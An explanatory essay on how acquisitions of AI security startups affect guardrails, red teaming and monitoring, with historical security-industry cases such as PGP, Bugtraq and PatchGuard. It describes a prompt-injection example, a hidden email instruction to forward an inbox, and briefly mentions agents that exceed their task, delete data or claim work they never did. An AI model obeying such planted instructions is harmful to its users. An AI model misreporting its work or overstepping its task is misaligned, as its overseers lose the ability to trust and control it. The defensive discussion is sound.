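# How large vendors' purchases of AI security startups shape which safety problems get solved

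## What AI security companies sell and why large vendors buy them

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the organisations that use them, from attack, misuse and data loss. A market for it grew as companies began using chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools and other software, often with a user's permissions. Many of the firms in this market are startups. Since August 2024, large security, networking and AI companies have bought a good number of them and now sell the startups' work in suites, which are sets of products that one vendor sells under one contract. Most of the buyers are incumbents, meaning established vendors that have many customers and can either buy a startup's product or copy it.

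The Agent Security Index, a directory that checks its entries against vendors' websites, listed 102 tools for securing agents on 20 November 2026 and marked 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. A broader directory, Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), listed 457 vendors in October 2026, so the field is still crowded. SentinelOne, an incumbent, owns Prompt Security.

These purchases leave fewer companies deciding what to build next. Some AI dangers mainly harm people who never buy security software, and whether anyone works on those dangers depends partly on what the new owners can sell.

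### The products

The most familiar product is the guardrail, software that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI model and blocks what breaks a rule. One example is LLM Guard, a toolkit from the startup Protect AI that is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse its code. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, counts 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs. According to Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, the toolkit looks for leaking data and harmful language and tries to stop prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that summarises email might read a message with an instruction, in white text on a white page, to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The input scanner has to catch that instruction before the model acts on it.

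Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The startup Dreadnode automates this. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, reported that its platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the problems by severity and maps them to published security standards. A catalogue of known attacks works well for finding failures that somebody has already seen, but finding a new kind of failure still takes a person who goes looking for it.

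Companies also download trained models made by others, and some common file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can therefore use a model on a public website to get into a company's network. Protect AI offers a free scanner, ModelScan, that checks model files for such code before anyone loads them.

Observability products record each step an AI system takes so that people can inspect and explain what it did. Fiddler, the other startup in Otto's report, traces an agent's decisions, flags drifting behaviour and made-up answers, and keeps records for auditors. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security vendor CrowdStrike, called it "the flight recorder for every agent".

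A recorder only helps with agents the company knows about, and staff often set up agents without telling anyone. Inventory products search for these agents and list what each one can access. Prompt Security's software does this for agents and for the servers through which they call outside tools. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that AIR Security, a newer firm, checks plugins and tool servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

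An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. Industry analyst Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, compares an agent to an employee with access credentials and notes that excessive permissions can turn a small error into a serious incident. He also argues that testing an agent once before launch is not enough. The provider may update the model, an engineer may connect a new data source, or a business team may let an agent that used to answer questions start making transactions. Each change alters the risk, which is a good reason to monitor agents continuously and to sell that monitoring as a subscription.

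### Where security and safety part

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including harm a system causes when nobody attacks it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as resilience against deliberate attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

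Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental damage. Someone who deliberately rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, so to guard against tampering the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Tools for one problem may not help with the other, and a system can pass one test while failing the other. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that drives well but that hackers can take over, and a medical system that keeps its data private but gives biased results.

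People use the terms "safety" and "security" differently. The 2025 International AI Safety Report classes malicious use of AI as a safety problem, but Lin and colleagues, who cite the report, would class most of it as a security problem under their own scheme.

The two fields overlap most clearly when agents exceed their task. Otto describes agents that hold valid credentials and use approved tools but ignore instructions or claim work they never completed. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices and it also deletes the accounts ledger. No attacker is involved, but the permission limits, logs and off switch that would contain a hijacked agent would also contain this one. A security vendor can therefore sell much the same product for both problems.

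Other safety problems are well outside what that product covers. Lin and colleagues include in AI safety the unlikely but very serious case of an advanced system that pursues the wrong objectives with greater than human ability. A filter or log at one customer's site can do little about how a developer trained such a system, or about the harm it might do to people elsewhere.

Vendors may mean something narrower by "safety". Kurtz presented CrowdStrike's plans as a move from security to safety, which he described as "letting AI run at full speed, inside the business", under human control. Safety in this sense protects the customer. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain had also begun to narrow the term by framing AI safety mainly as a security issue, and that this approach might leave out concerns such as bias in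 automated decisions.

### Why incumbents buy and startups sell

By autumn 2025, eight major vendors had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on startups that secure companies' use of AI, according to Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, says one reason was speed, because older security tools could not recognise prompt injection or a tampered model, and buying a working product was quicker than building one. The vendors also wanted specialists with doctorates, who are scarce. Forrester thinks the main reason was that no vendor wanted to be the only large one with nothing to tell customers about AI security. That motive calls for some caution, since a vendor can use a product in sales presentations even if it isn't especially good.

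Sometimes the buyer wants the staff and the technology but not the product. According to GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition*, Apple's deal with WhyLabs, which made monitoring software, gave Apple a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the startup's intellectual property and the right to offer jobs to certain employees.

For the startup, the main attraction is distribution. An incumbent has capital and existing contracts with thousands of companies that the startup would otherwise have to win one by one. Forrester adds that selling early looked sensible because security chiefs' budgets were under pressure and many countries had begun to demand local staff and infrastructure, which a young firm can hardly afford. A sale also repays investors, who get their money back only when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange.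 Gautier's *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* cites research showing that acquisition has become the main exit for startups.

Customers also benefit, because they get model scanning, prompt filtering and data loss controls inside a firewall or monitoring system they already run, and no longer have to fit separate products together. Forrester cautions that the integration takes time and advises customers to ask whether the vendor will charge separately for these features. The vendor may instead bundle its products, selling them together so that an added feature costs the customer little or nothing extra. Bundling can put a guardrail into many more companies than a startup could reach alone, but startups selling rival guardrails must then compete with a price close to zero.

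### What happens to the product

A buyer can keep a product separate, merge it into a suite, stop developing it, shut it down or publicly release its code. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, traced what happened to 327 companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. By January 2025, 19% still sold a product under the original brand and on their own website, and another 12% had become part of one of the buyer's products. For 48%, the product, name and website had all disappeared without an announcement, while for 13% the buyer had announced that the product was being discontinued. Bottan and Gautier could not determine what happened to the rest.

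Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, found that the same five buyers had discontinued 46 of the 56 AI products they acquired in those years, or 82%, compared with about 61% across all industries. However, a security vendor that buys a guardrail because its customers are asking for one has more reason to keep selling it than these technology giants do.

AI security already has examples of each outcome. According to the Agent Security Index, Check Point turned Lakera Guard into Check Point AI Guardrails, and F5 did much the same with CalypsoAI, whose old web address now leads to F5's product. Prompt Security keeps its own name and website, but SentinelOne also builds the software into its platform, so the line between separate and merged products is not always clear.

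LLM Guard is an example of a frozen tool. Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, Protect AI. The last release was in May 2025, and development and maintenance have ended, according to a notice posted on the project's page in July 2026. Anyone can still copy the code, but without updates the filter will become less effective as attackers find new ways to phrase injections.

Customers can get less than four weeks' notice that a product is closing. Humanloop (2025), whose platform helped companies evaluate their AI applications, told customers on 13 August 2025 that it had joined the AI developer Anthropic and would shut down the platform on 8 September. Customers who had not exported their data by then would permanently lose access to it.

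A public release sometimes helps a product's users, but they may have to maintain the software themselves. WhyLabs published its whole platform in January 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use, and ended the hosted service in March. It accepts no outside contributions or feature requests and makes no updates in response to users' reports. A company that depends on the software must therefore maintain its own copy, and LLM Guard's users are in a similar position. Other buyers have promised more. OpenAI said it would keep improving the open-source version of Promptfoo, a red-teaming tool, while building the technology into its own Frontier platform, according to SecurityWeek. Red Hat, an open-source software company, said it planned to open up the safety-testing technology of Chatterbox Labs "over time".

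### How a roadmap ranks problems

Once a product is part of a suite, its future depends on the vendor's roadmap, the ordered list of what the vendor plans to build. An invented example shows how a roadmap can go wrong even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

Problem A affects 5,000 customers. Each has a 10% chance of losing $1 million to it every year, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Each customer would therefore pay up to $100,000 a year to eliminate it, and together they would pay up to $500 million.

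Problem B has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, twice that of Problem A. But only 1% of the damage would fall on the vendor's customers, and the rest would fall on people who have no contract with the vendor. The customers' expected loss is therefore $10 million a year, which is the most they would pay.

If each solution costs $50 million a year to build and run, the vendor can earn up to $450 million a year on A but would lose at least $40 million a year on B. The vendor therefore builds the solution to A, even though B does more harm. For B to bring in as much as A, customers would have to bear half of B's damage instead of a hundredth. A law that made customers liable for harm to outsiders could raise their share, and a government could also pay for the work directly.

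Real customers do not know the odds this precisely. They may ignore a disaster that has never happened, or overpay after reading about one. An independent startup faces the same customers, so an acquisition does not create the gap between A and B. But it may leave less room for exceptions. A founder with a research interest, a grant or a patient investor can work on B at a loss for a while, whereas a manager at a large vendor has to justify B over every other feature planned for the suite.

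### Judging a purchase

Four outcomes are worth following in every wave of purchases. The first is innovation, or whether new and better protections keep appearing. The second is interoperability, the ability of products from different vendors to exchange data and act on each other's systems. The third is attention to rare threats, which seldom occur or affect few paying customers, however great the harm. Problem B is an example. The fourth is independent research, in which no firm that sells the product under study decides what is asked or published. A single purchase can help with one of these and hurt another, for instance if thousands of companies get a good guardrail but the startup's researchers stop publishing.

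Judging these effects requires comparing what happened after the sale with what the startup would have done unsold, and many startups would have failed. Competition authorities worry most about killer acquisitions, in which a company buys another to stop its project. But Gautier points out that products also disappear because they sold badly, became obsolete or were never what the buyer wanted, and that it is impossible to separate these causes with the data. The technology may also outlive the product. In related work on patents, Gautier and a co-author found that buyers built more on the technology they had acquired, although the effect began to fade after a year and a half.

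Bottan and Gautier used a rough test for suspicious cases, checking whether the buyer closed the product soon after the purchase and already sold something similar. Fifteen of the announced closures came in the same calendar year as the purchase, and in six of those the buyer had its own alternative. They concluded that potentially harmful cases looked fairly rare but could still do damage. Their test covers only announced closures, so it leaves out the much larger group of products that disappeared without an announcement.

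Some AI security firms stay independent. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*), so a sale was not the only way to find capital. Some of the startups that incumbents bought might not have been able to do the same, since investors choose the firms they expect to succeed. HiddenLayer will also spend the money on a problem that plenty of companies will pay to solve, protecting AI coding agents while they run.

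## 1997 to 2005: security suites absorb encryption, research labs and public mailing lists

The first wave of purchases began in 1997, when the antivirus vendor McAfee Associates bought Network General, a maker of network analysis tools, and renamed itself Network Associates. It had 1,600 employees and sales of $612 million that year, according to *Network Associates, Inc*, a company profile on encyclopedia.com, and its main product was an integrated suite for managing and protecting networks. Its rival Symantec also grew by buying companies, and in July 2002 it announced three purchases on one day, for $355 million in cash. Fisher (2002) wrote in *Symantec Goes on Shopping Spree* that these purchases made Symantec the dominant vendor in the security market.

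The suites were good at getting antivirus software onto office computers and keeping it current. Antivirus software then worked mostly by comparing files with a list of known viruses, so it needed frequent updates. With a suite, an administrator could send each new list to every machine from one server, and by the mid-2000s most office computers had this kind of protection. McAfee claimed its antivirus package was on 100 million machines, according to Baseline, although some customers said the company had been slow to develop products in other areas. Rival vendors also shared virus samples quickly, a custom that The Register's *Symantec explains its ‘we spotted Slammer’ claim* called well established, so each vendor's customers benefited from what the others found.

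Network Associates and Symantec also bought firms whose work was harder to sell this way.

### PGP and email encryption

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) encrypts email and files so that only the intended recipient can read them. Phil Zimmermann released it for free in 1991, and his company PGP Inc. later sold it to businesses. On 1 December 1997, Network Associates (1997) announced that it would buy PGP Inc. and add encryption to its network products. A Wall Street Journal article posted in *PGP Inc Sold for $35M* (McLellan, 1997) valued the deal at $36 million.

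The buyer promoted key recovery, which lets someone other than the recipient, such as an employer or a government, decrypt messages. Zimmermann had told the US Senate that key recovery could "strengthen the hand of a police state", according to an article that Nuri circulated that week (*PRZ/PGP loses it*, 1997).

Zimmermann stayed for three years to guide PGP's development and oversee its cryptography. When he left in February 2001, he wrote in *Zimmermann leaves Network Associates* (Zimmermann, 2001) that the company now had "a different vision for PGP's future". He assured users that no version up to the current one contained a back door. But Webster (2001) reported in *Pretty Good Privacy creator resigns from Network Associates* that new managers had decided to publish less of the source code. Outsiders would therefore have less code to inspect when they checked later versions.

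Network Associates put PGP up for sale in October 2001. On 26 February 2002 it wrote to customers that it had found no suitable buyer and would immediately stop selling and developing the desktop and wireless products. Guerra (2002), in *PGP products from NA a thing of the past*, forwarded the letter to the developers of a free alternative. The company honoured existing support contracts and kept PGP's code for other products, including a firewall. In March, Network Associates (2002) told customers that it had closed the PGP Security unit and put the McAfee name on the products it was keeping.

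In Associated Press' *Network Associates discontinues PGP encryption software* (2002), a spokeswoman said most people downloaded PGP for free, which left little business in selling it to companies. She said there had been several offers, but none was attractive enough. Part of the difficulty was that Network Associates had built PGP's encryption into its other products and needed to keep the rights to it. This can happen with any startup's technology once a buyer has built it into a suite, because the buyer can no longer sell the original product outright, even if it doesn't want to keep it.

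The rights problem was resolved on 26 July 2002, when a new company, PGP Corporation, completed its purchase of the desktop and wireless products with $14 million from venture investors, while Network Associates kept the products that used PGP's code, according to CRN's *Network Associates Sells PGP Products To New Company*. By then, businesses had been unable to buy new licences for five months. The new company's founders included Phillip Dunkelberger, former chief executive of PGP Inc., and Jon Callas, its former chief scientist, as eWeek's *PGP Is Here to Stay* reported.

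Hettinga (2002), in *PGP Corp. Purchases PGP Desktop Encryption and Wireless Product Lines from NET*, forwarded the letter telling customers of the sale. In an earlier news story that Hettinga also circulated, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called PGP "a niche security product" and suggested that Network Associates had found the niche too small. Later figures fit that explanation. According to PGP Corporation's *PGP Corporate Backgrounder*, the new company had taken more than $100 million in orders over four years by October 2006, including over $40 million in the last 12 months. That year's orders exceeded the price of the whole firm in 1997 but equaled only about 7% of Network Associates' 1997 sales. A market of that size can support a specialist company and still seem like a distraction to the managers of a large security suite.

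PGP's users also had an alternative that no single company could discontinue. OpenPGP is a public standard for formatting encrypted messages so that programs from different makers can read each other's mail. Zimmermann left Network Associates to work on OpenPGP products at another firm and to found a consortium to help different vendors' versions work together (The Register, 2001). GnuPG, a free program written from scratch, follows the same standard. *GnuPG's 10th birthday* (Koch, 2007) dates its first, barely working version to 20 December 1997, less than three weeks after Network Associates announced the purchase. The sale may not have prompted it, since GnuPG also avoided patented methods that restricted the use of PGP. Version 1.0.0 followed in September 1999, and *GNU Privacy Guard 1.0.0 released* (Webster, 1999) listed it as a full replacement for PGP. A substitute had therefore been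 available for more than two years when sales of PGP stopped in 2002.

### The Trusted Information Systems laboratory

Network Associates bought Trusted Information Systems (TIS) in 1998. Steve Walker, a veteran of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had founded TIS in 1983. It sold a firewall called Gauntlet and did research for the NSA, the military research agency DARPA and other government bodies. Much of the research concerned secure operating systems. On an ordinary system, a program can usually open any file its user can open. TIS studied systems on which an administrator sets rules that neither the user nor the program can override. Such rules can stop an attacker who takes over a web server from reaching the payroll records. Vendors now want to limit AI agents' permissions for the same reason.

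The laboratory continued inside Network Associates. With DARPA funding, it helped build a framework for such rules that the free operating system FreeBSD adopted in 2003, so the public got some of the results regardless of what Network Associates chose to sell. Network Associates had already sold the Gauntlet firewall to Secure Computing, another security company, in February 2002, according to InternetNews' *Network Associates Sells PGP Line*.

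The parent company went back to the name McAfee in 2004, according to Virus Bulletin's *NAI reverts to McAfee* (2004). At the time it was selling businesses outside its core products. In January 2005 it agreed to sell the laboratory, by then called McAfee Research, to SPARTA, an engineering firm that worked mainly on defence and space systems. According to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee sells Research assets* (2005), the laboratory was studying intrusion prevention, malicious code and computer forensics, among other subjects, and SPARTA took over its existing research contracts. SPARTA later became part of Cobham, a British defence company.

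SC Media's *McAfee sells off research group* reported that McAfee wanted to streamline its business and reach an operating margin of 25%. Contract research can be profitable and still miss such a target. A laboratory that charges its costs plus a 10% fee earns a margin of about 9%, so the parent company's average margin rises when it sells the laboratory. McAfee kept a different research team, whose work on viruses and software flaws went directly into its antivirus products.

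The laboratory kept its specialists and contracts through the sale, but outsiders may have gained less from their work afterwards. According to SC Media, McAfee said the unit had already moved from unclassified to classified research. Classified results do not reach other vendors or the public. The purchase by Network Associates is only one possible cause of that change, because the government customers who paid for the research may have wanted it under any owner.

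### SecurityFocus and Bugtraq

Bugtraq was an email list on which anyone could describe a software flaw and how to exploit it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Scott Chasin started the list in 1993, when many vendors ignored reports of flaws and publicity was one of the few ways to make them act. SecurityFocus, a security company and website, took it over in 1999, and by February 2000 it had more than 40,000 subscribers.

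Symantec agreed in July 2002 to buy SecurityFocus for about $75 million and promised to keep running the Bugtraq mailing list (Symantec, 2002). The purchase also included a vulnerability database, which other vendors paid to use, and DeepSight, a paid service that warned customers of attacks using activity data from more than 15,000 partners in over 175 countries. InternetNews' *Will Symantec Keep SecurityFocus’ Disclosure Policy?* suggests that Symantec was more interested in these two products than in the list. It also quotes a user who thought that Symantec lacked credibility and that this alone was enough to spoil Bugtraq.

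Symantec told Bugtraq users that the list had to be independent to be effective and that the list's disclosure policy would stay. Symantec was more cautious with its own research, sharing exploit code only with trusted researchers. In the month of the announcement, John Cartwright and Len Rose founded a rival list, Full Disclosure, because they thought Bugtraq no longer published security problems immediately and in full (Willis, 2014, *Full Disclosure back in full*).

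The dispute became public in 2003. Thomas Kristensen of Secunia, a Danish security company, accused Symantec of delaying and partly censoring Bugtraq posts while informing its own customers in advance. Art Wong of Symantec, formerly chief executive of SecurityFocus, denied this, saying that everyone got Bugtraq messages at the same time and that the moderators treated flaws in Symantec's products like any others (Fisher, 2003, *Symantec Defends BugTraq Policies*). Secunia was launching a competing list, so both companies had a stake in the dispute.

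The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, gives some idea of what paying customers received. By Symantec's timeline, DeepSight's sensors detected unusual traffic at about 10 p.m. Pacific time and sent customers an automatic alert. The first Bugtraq posts appeared an hour later, and detailed public warnings followed at 2 a.m. Symantec had boasted of finding the worm hours before it spread rapidly, but The Register concluded that this was inflated marketing because the first alert contained only raw data. That data came from sensors, not from posts waiting on Bugtraq, so the episode doesn't support Kristensen's charge. However, researchers later noticed that posts waited over weekends because nobody was moderating, and that DeepSight used information from some of them.

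Bugtraq ended through neglect after further sales. Broadcom, a chip maker, bought Symantec's business division in November 2019, and the consultancy Accenture bought the part that included SecurityFocus in April 2020. The public vulnerability database had received its last entry in July 2019, and moderators stopped approving posts to the list in February 2020. Nobody announced either change. In *Saving Bugtraq*, Jericho (2021) describes sending three emails to the company's published addresses. Two bounced and nobody answered the third. An employee then spent months looking for the managers responsible and trying to persuade them to revive the list or give it away.

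On 15 January 2021, Bugtraq's administrators announced in SecurityFocus' *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021) that they were closing the mailing list. Two days later, after complaints from readers and colleagues, they promised in Accenture Security's *On Second Thought* (2021) to keep it running. That was the list's last message for more than five years. In August 2026, security researcher Jonathan Brossard announced that he had acquired SecurityFocus and the Bugtraq name, and he restarted the list as a free, independent project.

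By 2020 Bugtraq mattered much less than it had in 2002, and its owners were only partly to blame. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* attributes the decline to social changes and to bug bounties, which are payments that companies offer to people who report flaws to them privately. Researchers who still wanted to publish could use other lists. The oss-security list, which covers open-source software, carried 200 messages in the first 17 days of August 2026, according to Openwall's *oss-security mailing list* (2026). Full Disclosure is also still active. In November 2026 a researcher used it to report a weakness in a web firewall, and the vendor disputed the report, according to the *Security Mailing List Archive*. A vendor-owned list might be slow to approve that kind of message.

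Full Disclosure was independent, but Cartwright still closed it in March 2014 when a researcher demanded the removal of many old messages. Gordon Lyon, who already kept a public archive of the list, started a successor within about a week. According to Willis, Lyon argued that a mailing list resists censorship because each message goes at once to thousands of people who keep their own copies.

The archived material may have been harder to replace than the discussion. According to an announcement from Bugtraq (2026), the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities contains more than 120,000 references to Bugtraq and SecurityFocus, and SecurityFocus is a primary technical reference for about a third of the entries. The announcement credits another researcher, Solar Designer, with preserving the list's archives.

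### @stake and L0phtCrack

Battery Ventures, an investment firm, helped found the consultancy @stake in 1999. The next year, @stake merged with the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who had told Congress that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Large companies paid @stake to find weaknesses in their systems. It also sold L0phtCrack, which guesses passwords by trying dictionary words and then combinations of characters. Administrators used it to find employees with weak passwords before attackers could do so with similar tools. According to Decipher's *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out’*, L0phtCrack had become the standard tool for this purpose and a major source of income for the L0pht.

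Symantec bought @stake in 2004 and decided that selling L0phtCrack would violate American export rules on cryptography. BetaNews' *After years in eclipse, fresh L0phtCrack version released* (2009) reports that Symantec stopped selling and supporting the tool in 2006. A large company with customers worldwide has more to lose from breaking export rules than a small consultancy does, and one password tool brought in too little to justify much legal risk. Both considerations applied whether or not administrators still needed the tool.

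Peiter Zatko, who wrote the original program, and other early authors bought back L0phtCrack in 2009 and released a new version. They sold it to a company called Terahash in 2020 but took it back in July 2021, when Terahash fell behind on its payments. The code then became open source, as SecurityWeek's *Password Auditing Tool L0phtCrack Released Open Source* reported, and the project began looking for volunteers to maintain it. Chris Wysopal, another @stake researcher, who had adapted L0phtCrack for Windows, co-founded Veracode in 2006 to scan companies' software for flaws.

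### The monoculture paper

@stake's best-known dispute over independent research took place a year before Symantec bought it. *CyberInsecurity*, published by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues on 24 September 2003, argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a security risk. Dan Geer, the lead author, was @stake's chief technology officer, and Microsoft was an @stake customer.

Geer and colleagues compared computers running the same software to a field planted with a single crop. They reasoned that an attack can threaten a whole society either by hitting something irreplaceable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or by spreading from machine to machine without limit. Defenders can concentrate on the few irreplaceable machines, but they cannot guard millions of home and office computers in the same way. Most of those computers ran Windows, whose market share one estimate put above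 97%. A worm that infected one Windows machine could probably infect the next through the same flaw.

A backup machine protects against a random breakdown, such as a failed disk, because its own disk is unlikely to fail at the same moment. But if both machines run the same software, a worm that exploits a flaw in the first can exploit it in the backup as well. The remedy was therefore to use different kinds of software.

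Suppose 100 hospitals run one operating system, and each year there is a 2% chance that a worm shuts them all down. If half of them switch to another system with its own, unrelated 2% risk, the average stays at two hospital shutdowns a year. But the chance that all 100 shut down in the same year falls from 2% to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A year in which 50 hospitals shut down becomes more likely, but patients can go to the other 50.

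Each hospital's own risk is 2% in both cases. A hospital that switches pays for new software and training, while the benefit goes to the whole region, so no hospital has much reason to go first. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to act. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the interfaces its programs use to exchange data, so that customers could replace one part without replacing everything.

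Their case against Microsoft's code was weaker. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competitors' and would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They based the flaw estimate on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, not on a count of flaws. The argument about shared weaknesses does not depend on this estimate, since even a well-written system can spread a worm if everybody uses it.

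Geer lost his job over the paper. @stake said he left on 23 September, the day before publication. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), the company said that it had not approved his participation or the paper's release, and that the paper's opinions were "not in line with @Stake's views". EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported that @stake had fired him. Geer had presented the work as independent research. The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also said that the authors had reached their conclusions on their own, although its members included competitors of Microsoft and it had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases.

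These accounts do not establish that Microsoft asked @stake to act. An employer may also object when a senior employee puts the company's name on a controversial paper without permission. Still, researchers at other firms could see that criticizing a large customer might put their jobs at risk. @stake's independence at the time had not protected its chief technology officer.

### Replies to the paper

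Some critics accepted that a monoculture of standardised computers was risky but thought the alternative too expensive. Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, argued that the savings from standardisation can outweigh the risks. An organisation with two operating systems has to train staff on both, test every program twice and install two sets of security updates. If it does this badly, the second system may add more weaknesses than it removes. The organisation also pays these costs every year to guard against a disaster that may never happen.

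Others doubted that using a mix of systems would keep the risks separate. Michael Gartenberg, an industry analyst, said in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that attackers go after any popular system, and that Macintosh users regularly had virus problems when Apple's market share was larger. He thought the real weak point was the connections between systems. Linux and other open-source products also had flaws.

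Different systems can also share a flaw, for example when both include the same borrowed code. In the hospital example, suppose that 0.5 percentage points of each system's 2% risk come from shared code. The chance of losing all 100 hospitals in one year is then about 0.52%, which is 13 times the figure for unrelated systems but only about a quarter of the original 2%. Mixing systems therefore helps less than the number of vendors alone would suggest, and the benefit depends on what the products have in common.

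Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a national and even a global risk but found the paper unsatisfactory. In March 2006 Microsoft announced a limited form of diversity within Windows. The next version, Vista, would scramble the arrangement of code so that an attack written for one machine might fail on another. Geer saw "total vindication" in the company's new direction, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling costs customers much less than running a second operating system, and it makes some worms harder to write. It offers no protection when a vendor sends the same faulty update to all its customers, as happened in the outage of July 2024.

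## 2003 to 2013: Microsoft and Intel enter security, and regulators set access conditions

Microsoft bought the antivirus technology of GeCAD, a small Romanian company, in June 2003, three months before Geer and colleagues published their warning about Windows. Microsoft had included an antivirus program in MS-DOS 6 in 1993, but another company supplied it, and users had to fetch and install the updates themselves. With GeCAD's technology, Microsoft could build its own antivirus program. Microsoft also stopped selling GeCAD's RAV AntiVirus, which scanned mail on Linux servers, so those customers had to find another supplier.

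In December 2004 Microsoft bought GIANT Company Software, whose program removed spyware (software that secretly records what a user does). Microsoft gave the program away and later renamed it Windows Defender. In 2005 it bought Sybari Software, whose product scanned email on company servers with engines from several antivirus vendors at once.

Microsoft first tried to charge home users for antivirus protection. Windows Live OneCare went on sale in May 2006 at $49.95 a year for up to three computers. Microsoft stopped selling it in June 2009 and three months later released a free replacement, Microsoft Security Essentials. In October 2012 it built the same protection into Windows 8 under the Defender name, so users no longer had to download it. Defender switched off when another vendor's antivirus program was running.

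### The dispute over PatchGuard

By 2006 Microsoft sold antivirus software and controlled the operating system that its competitors' products ran on. That autumn Symantec and McAfee accused it of locking them out of part of the next version, Windows Vista.

The dispute was about the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can do. When a program needs to open a file, it sends a request to the kernel, which uses a table to find the code for opening files. Some antivirus programs altered this table so that they received the request first and could inspect the file and block it. Rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in a system, used the same method. For example, a rootkit that intercepts requests to list files can leave its own files off the list.

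Microsoft had never supported such changes, and in 2005 it began enforcing this on 64-bit Windows with PatchGuard, officially called Kernel Patch Protection. PatchGuard periodically checked the table and other protected parts of the kernel, and shut the computer down if anything had changed. According to eWeek, Microsoft didn't add it to 32-bit Windows because some vendors had come to rely on altering the kernel.

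Microsoft had other reasons besides rootkits. Ben Fathi, who ran Windows security, complained that vendors' products broke every time Microsoft changed something in the kernel. Microsoft also learned from crash reports that legitimate programs often brought computers down by altering the kernel.

George Samenuk, McAfee's chief executive, answered in an open letter, reprinted in Softpedia's *Dear computer users around the world* (2006). He wrote that hackers had already cracked Vista's kernel, so the lock would mainly hinder security companies. He also used the monoculture argument against letting Microsoft supply both the operating system and its security.

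The letter was misleading in one respect, since a reader would think that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista. eWeek's columnist called it dishonest for this reason. Microsoft also said that its own security products would stay out of the kernel, according to eWeek, and OneCare had never altered the kernel. ESET, Trend Micro and several other vendors did not alter it in their standard settings either. Symantec and McAfee were therefore partly defending an unsupported method they had built into their products. But the restriction did make Symantec's antivirus software less able to protect customers from new, unknown attacks on 64-bit Windows.

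Samenuk was right that PatchGuard could not keep everyone out. Device drivers run with the same privileges as the kernel, and researchers had described several ways around PatchGuard in January 2006. It still made attacks harder. Conover worked for Symantec, so he had little reason to flatter Microsoft. In *Windows Vista Kernel Mode Security*, he found weaknesses in Vista's new kernel protections but judged that together the protections had dramatically reduced the number of places to attack.

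Channel Insider's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* reports that Symantec wanted interfaces through which certified vendors could install code that bypassed PatchGuard. That would have suited Symantec, but a startup might have struggled to get certified, and the interfaces would have given attackers another possible route into the kernel.

Microsoft announced a compromise on 13 October 2006 in response to antitrust concerns from the European Commission (Evers, 2006, *Security firms skeptical about Vista shift*). PatchGuard would stay, but Microsoft would create new interfaces through which security products could monitor the kernel. Vendors could also turn off parts of the Windows Security Center, Vista's built-in status screen, when customers installed a competing one. An analyst at the research firm Gartner called these "acceptable compromises" in CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel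 To Security Vendors*. The Commission, however, stressed that it had not given Vista a "green light" (Agence Europe, 2006).

Microsoft published draft interfaces that December. According to CRN's *Microsoft Releases Vista Kernel APIs To Rival Security Firms*, they let a security product control whether a program could start and protected the product from tampering. A Symantec vice president had already said of the plan, "It's not enough". The final interfaces came with Vista's first service pack in early 2008, about a year after Vista went on sale to the public.

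Security vendors could now do much of their old work through supported interfaces, and customers could expect fewer crashes. But a vendor with a new idea for detecting attacks might need an interface that did not exist yet. Microsoft would decide which interfaces to build first, using criteria it published, so competitors' innovation now depended partly on Microsoft's plans.

### The 2009 undertaking

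Microsoft made a broader promise three years later, in a public undertaking given on 16 December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). It agreed to let other companies' software work with Windows, Office and several server products on an equal footing with its own. The Commission had raised competition concerns about these products, but Microsoft did not admit any abuse. It also made separate commitments about web browsers the same day (SCL, *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest*, 2009).

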